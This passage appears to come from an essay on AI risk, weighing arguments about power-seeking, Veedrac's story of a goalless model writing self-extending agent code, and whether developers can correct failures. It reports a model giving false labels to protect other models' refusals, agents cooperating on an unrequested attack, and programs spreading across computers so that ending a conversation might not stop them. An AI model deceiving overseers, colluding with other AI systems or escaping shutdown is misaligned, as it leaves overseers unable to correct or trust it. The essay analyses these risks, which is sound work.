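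The commenter was defending the general value of consequentialist reasoning, which Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* defines as choosing actions on the basis of their predicted consequences. Another commenter agreed that powerful systems will often have an incentive to seek power, but doubted that this incentive must become their main motive. A pure consequentialist asked to write a program would look for the action that makes it most likely that the program gets written, and would favour taking over the world if that raised the probability from 99% to 99.9%. A system trained to write code may never make that comparison. It could follow the argument for taking over the world, find no mistake in it and carry on coding, as a person might agree that an argument is valid and feel no urge to act on it.

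This second commenter pointed to research on expertise. Novices work out the consequences of each option, while experts often recognise the right move immediately from long practice. But the commenter admitted that people could not have landed on the moon without reasoning about consequences, and that people combine the two ways of thinking. A chess master, for example, sees promising moves at once and then calculates where they lead.

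The first commenter thought we would learn more from fierce competition with large rewards for success and few limits on time or resources. The commenter was not interested in examples of people failing at consequentialist reasoning, since there are many ways to fail. A third participant objected that no real thing optimises anything perfectly, and asked what the evidence from economics was meant to support.

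The two main positions can both be right for a while. Training may produce systems that write code without working out how to maximise the chance that the code exists, and competition may later favour systems that do work this out. But the usefulness of reasoning about consequences is not enough to show that competition favours ruthlessness. Many companies survive in competitive markets while obeying the law and passing up profitable crimes, because courts and customers punish such crimes. How far competition rewards ruthlessness depends on who can punish it, and courts might be unable to punish a machine much more powerful than they are.

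Calling a system "shaped" is not fully reassuring either. Training had presumably shaped Claude Mythos Preview to care about ethics, but it still chose an answer for its consequences when it gave false labels to protect other models' refusals. The second commenter would not have wanted to build an AGI based on this argument alone.

### A dangerous plan from a system without wants

Most of these arguments rely on the assumption that a dangerous system must pursue something. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac tells a story about a dangerous language model that is very good at answering questions but has no goals. It has no memory between uses, can do only the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought, and has no information about which computer it runs on. Its makers have therefore stopped worrying about it.

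A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a few lines of code. The code prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again to write a program for each one, and runs all the programs.

The model does this because it has learned to give good answers, and code that automatically tries many ideas is a good answer to a question about getting a lot of paperclips. The model has no hidden motive. The user in the story reads the code, sees that it could do almost anything, and decides not to run it.

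Veedrac then considers what could happen if somebody did. The code might crash, or it might place a dozen online orders for paperclips. But one copy of the model might identify poor coordination between the programs and suggest tracking the time left, which would require rewriting the program that started that copy. Further copies might add other improvements, such as handling errors or storing results in a shared database, until one well-organised group of programs shut the rest down. The result would be a powerful agent that pursues paperclips, although the model itself is unchanged and still has no goals.

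In "Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth", Veedrac argues that the danger is optimality, the power to find answers that work very well. Agents are the teeth because setting an agent to work is such an effective way to get things done that good answers to difficult requests will tend to involve one. Yudkowsky has similarly argued that if a certain plan would produce more paperclips by killing the programmers, this is a fact about the world and not about the mind of whoever finds the plan.

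Turner has noted, however, that training produces systems that tend to generate some plans more than others; it does not pick at random from all the plans that would work. A model that has learned from human writing will probably suggest a wholesaler long before it suggests self-improving software. The early steps of Veedrac's story are easy to believe, but the later ones require many copies of the model to extend the task in the same direction, unasked and without a serious mistake.

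One safeguard in Veedrac's story was that the user had to read the code and choose to run it. That safeguard has since weakened, because developers now train language-model agents to write and execute commands without waiting for a person to approve each one. People can still limit what the commands may do, but fewer of them read every line.

The request in the story is also modest. It has a deadline, and the original code stops after trying each idea on its list. If the programs caused a disaster before morning, they would do so while pursuing a limited goal. Kennaway's rocket already showed that a machine can kill without pursuing a goal relentlessly. Veedrac adds that a plan can be dangerous because it is effective, even if nobody has built or asked for a maximiser.

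### Mistakes that people can correct

More optimistic people tend to answer that systems without lasting goals will fail in small ways, and that developers will fix each failure as it appears. *The bullseye framework* gives a reason to expect such failures. Developers remove the faults that affect a system's main job, but have little reason to find the others. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories, which did not harm his chess. An AI could likewise be brilliant in one field and foolish in others, and would probably make mistakes at tasks nobody had trained it for, such as conquering the planet.

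*The bullseye framework* also raises the difficulty that developers may well train an AI in strategic planning, persuasion and controlling physical machinery, because these skills are useful at work. They are also most of what a conqueror would need. An AI might have these skills without having practised a conquest, so its first attempt could still go wrong, but this is weaker protection than Fischer's ignorance of politics.

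A failure may also affect more copies of a model than it first appears to. A model that makes a harmful mistake once in a million tasks and performs 100 million tasks a day will make about 100 such mistakes a day. If they occur independently, people can deal with them one by one. But if the same news story or software update triggers the same mistake in every copy, all of the copies could fail in the same hour.

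Grace compared future AI with companies and other organisations, which can do far more than any individual, seek power, and have goals that do not quite match everyone else's. Yet people keep them more or less under control. One reader replied that a company is made of people, who can refuse to take part or talk to a journalist, while copies of an AI might not disagree with each other. The Hugging Face attack partly supports both views. Hundreds of agents cooperated on something nobody had asked for, but at least one recognised the harm and refused.

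A lasting goal has its largest effect on how a system responds to correction. If an agent with no aim beyond today's task deletes the wrong files, its developers can restore them and retrain it, and the agent has no reason to interfere. A fanatic would treat the retraining as Fred treated the blue paint. Veedrac's story shows how one kind of failure might turn into the other. By the end, the programs have spread across a cluster of computers and pass the goal on in the prompts they write, so ending the user's original conversation might not stop them.
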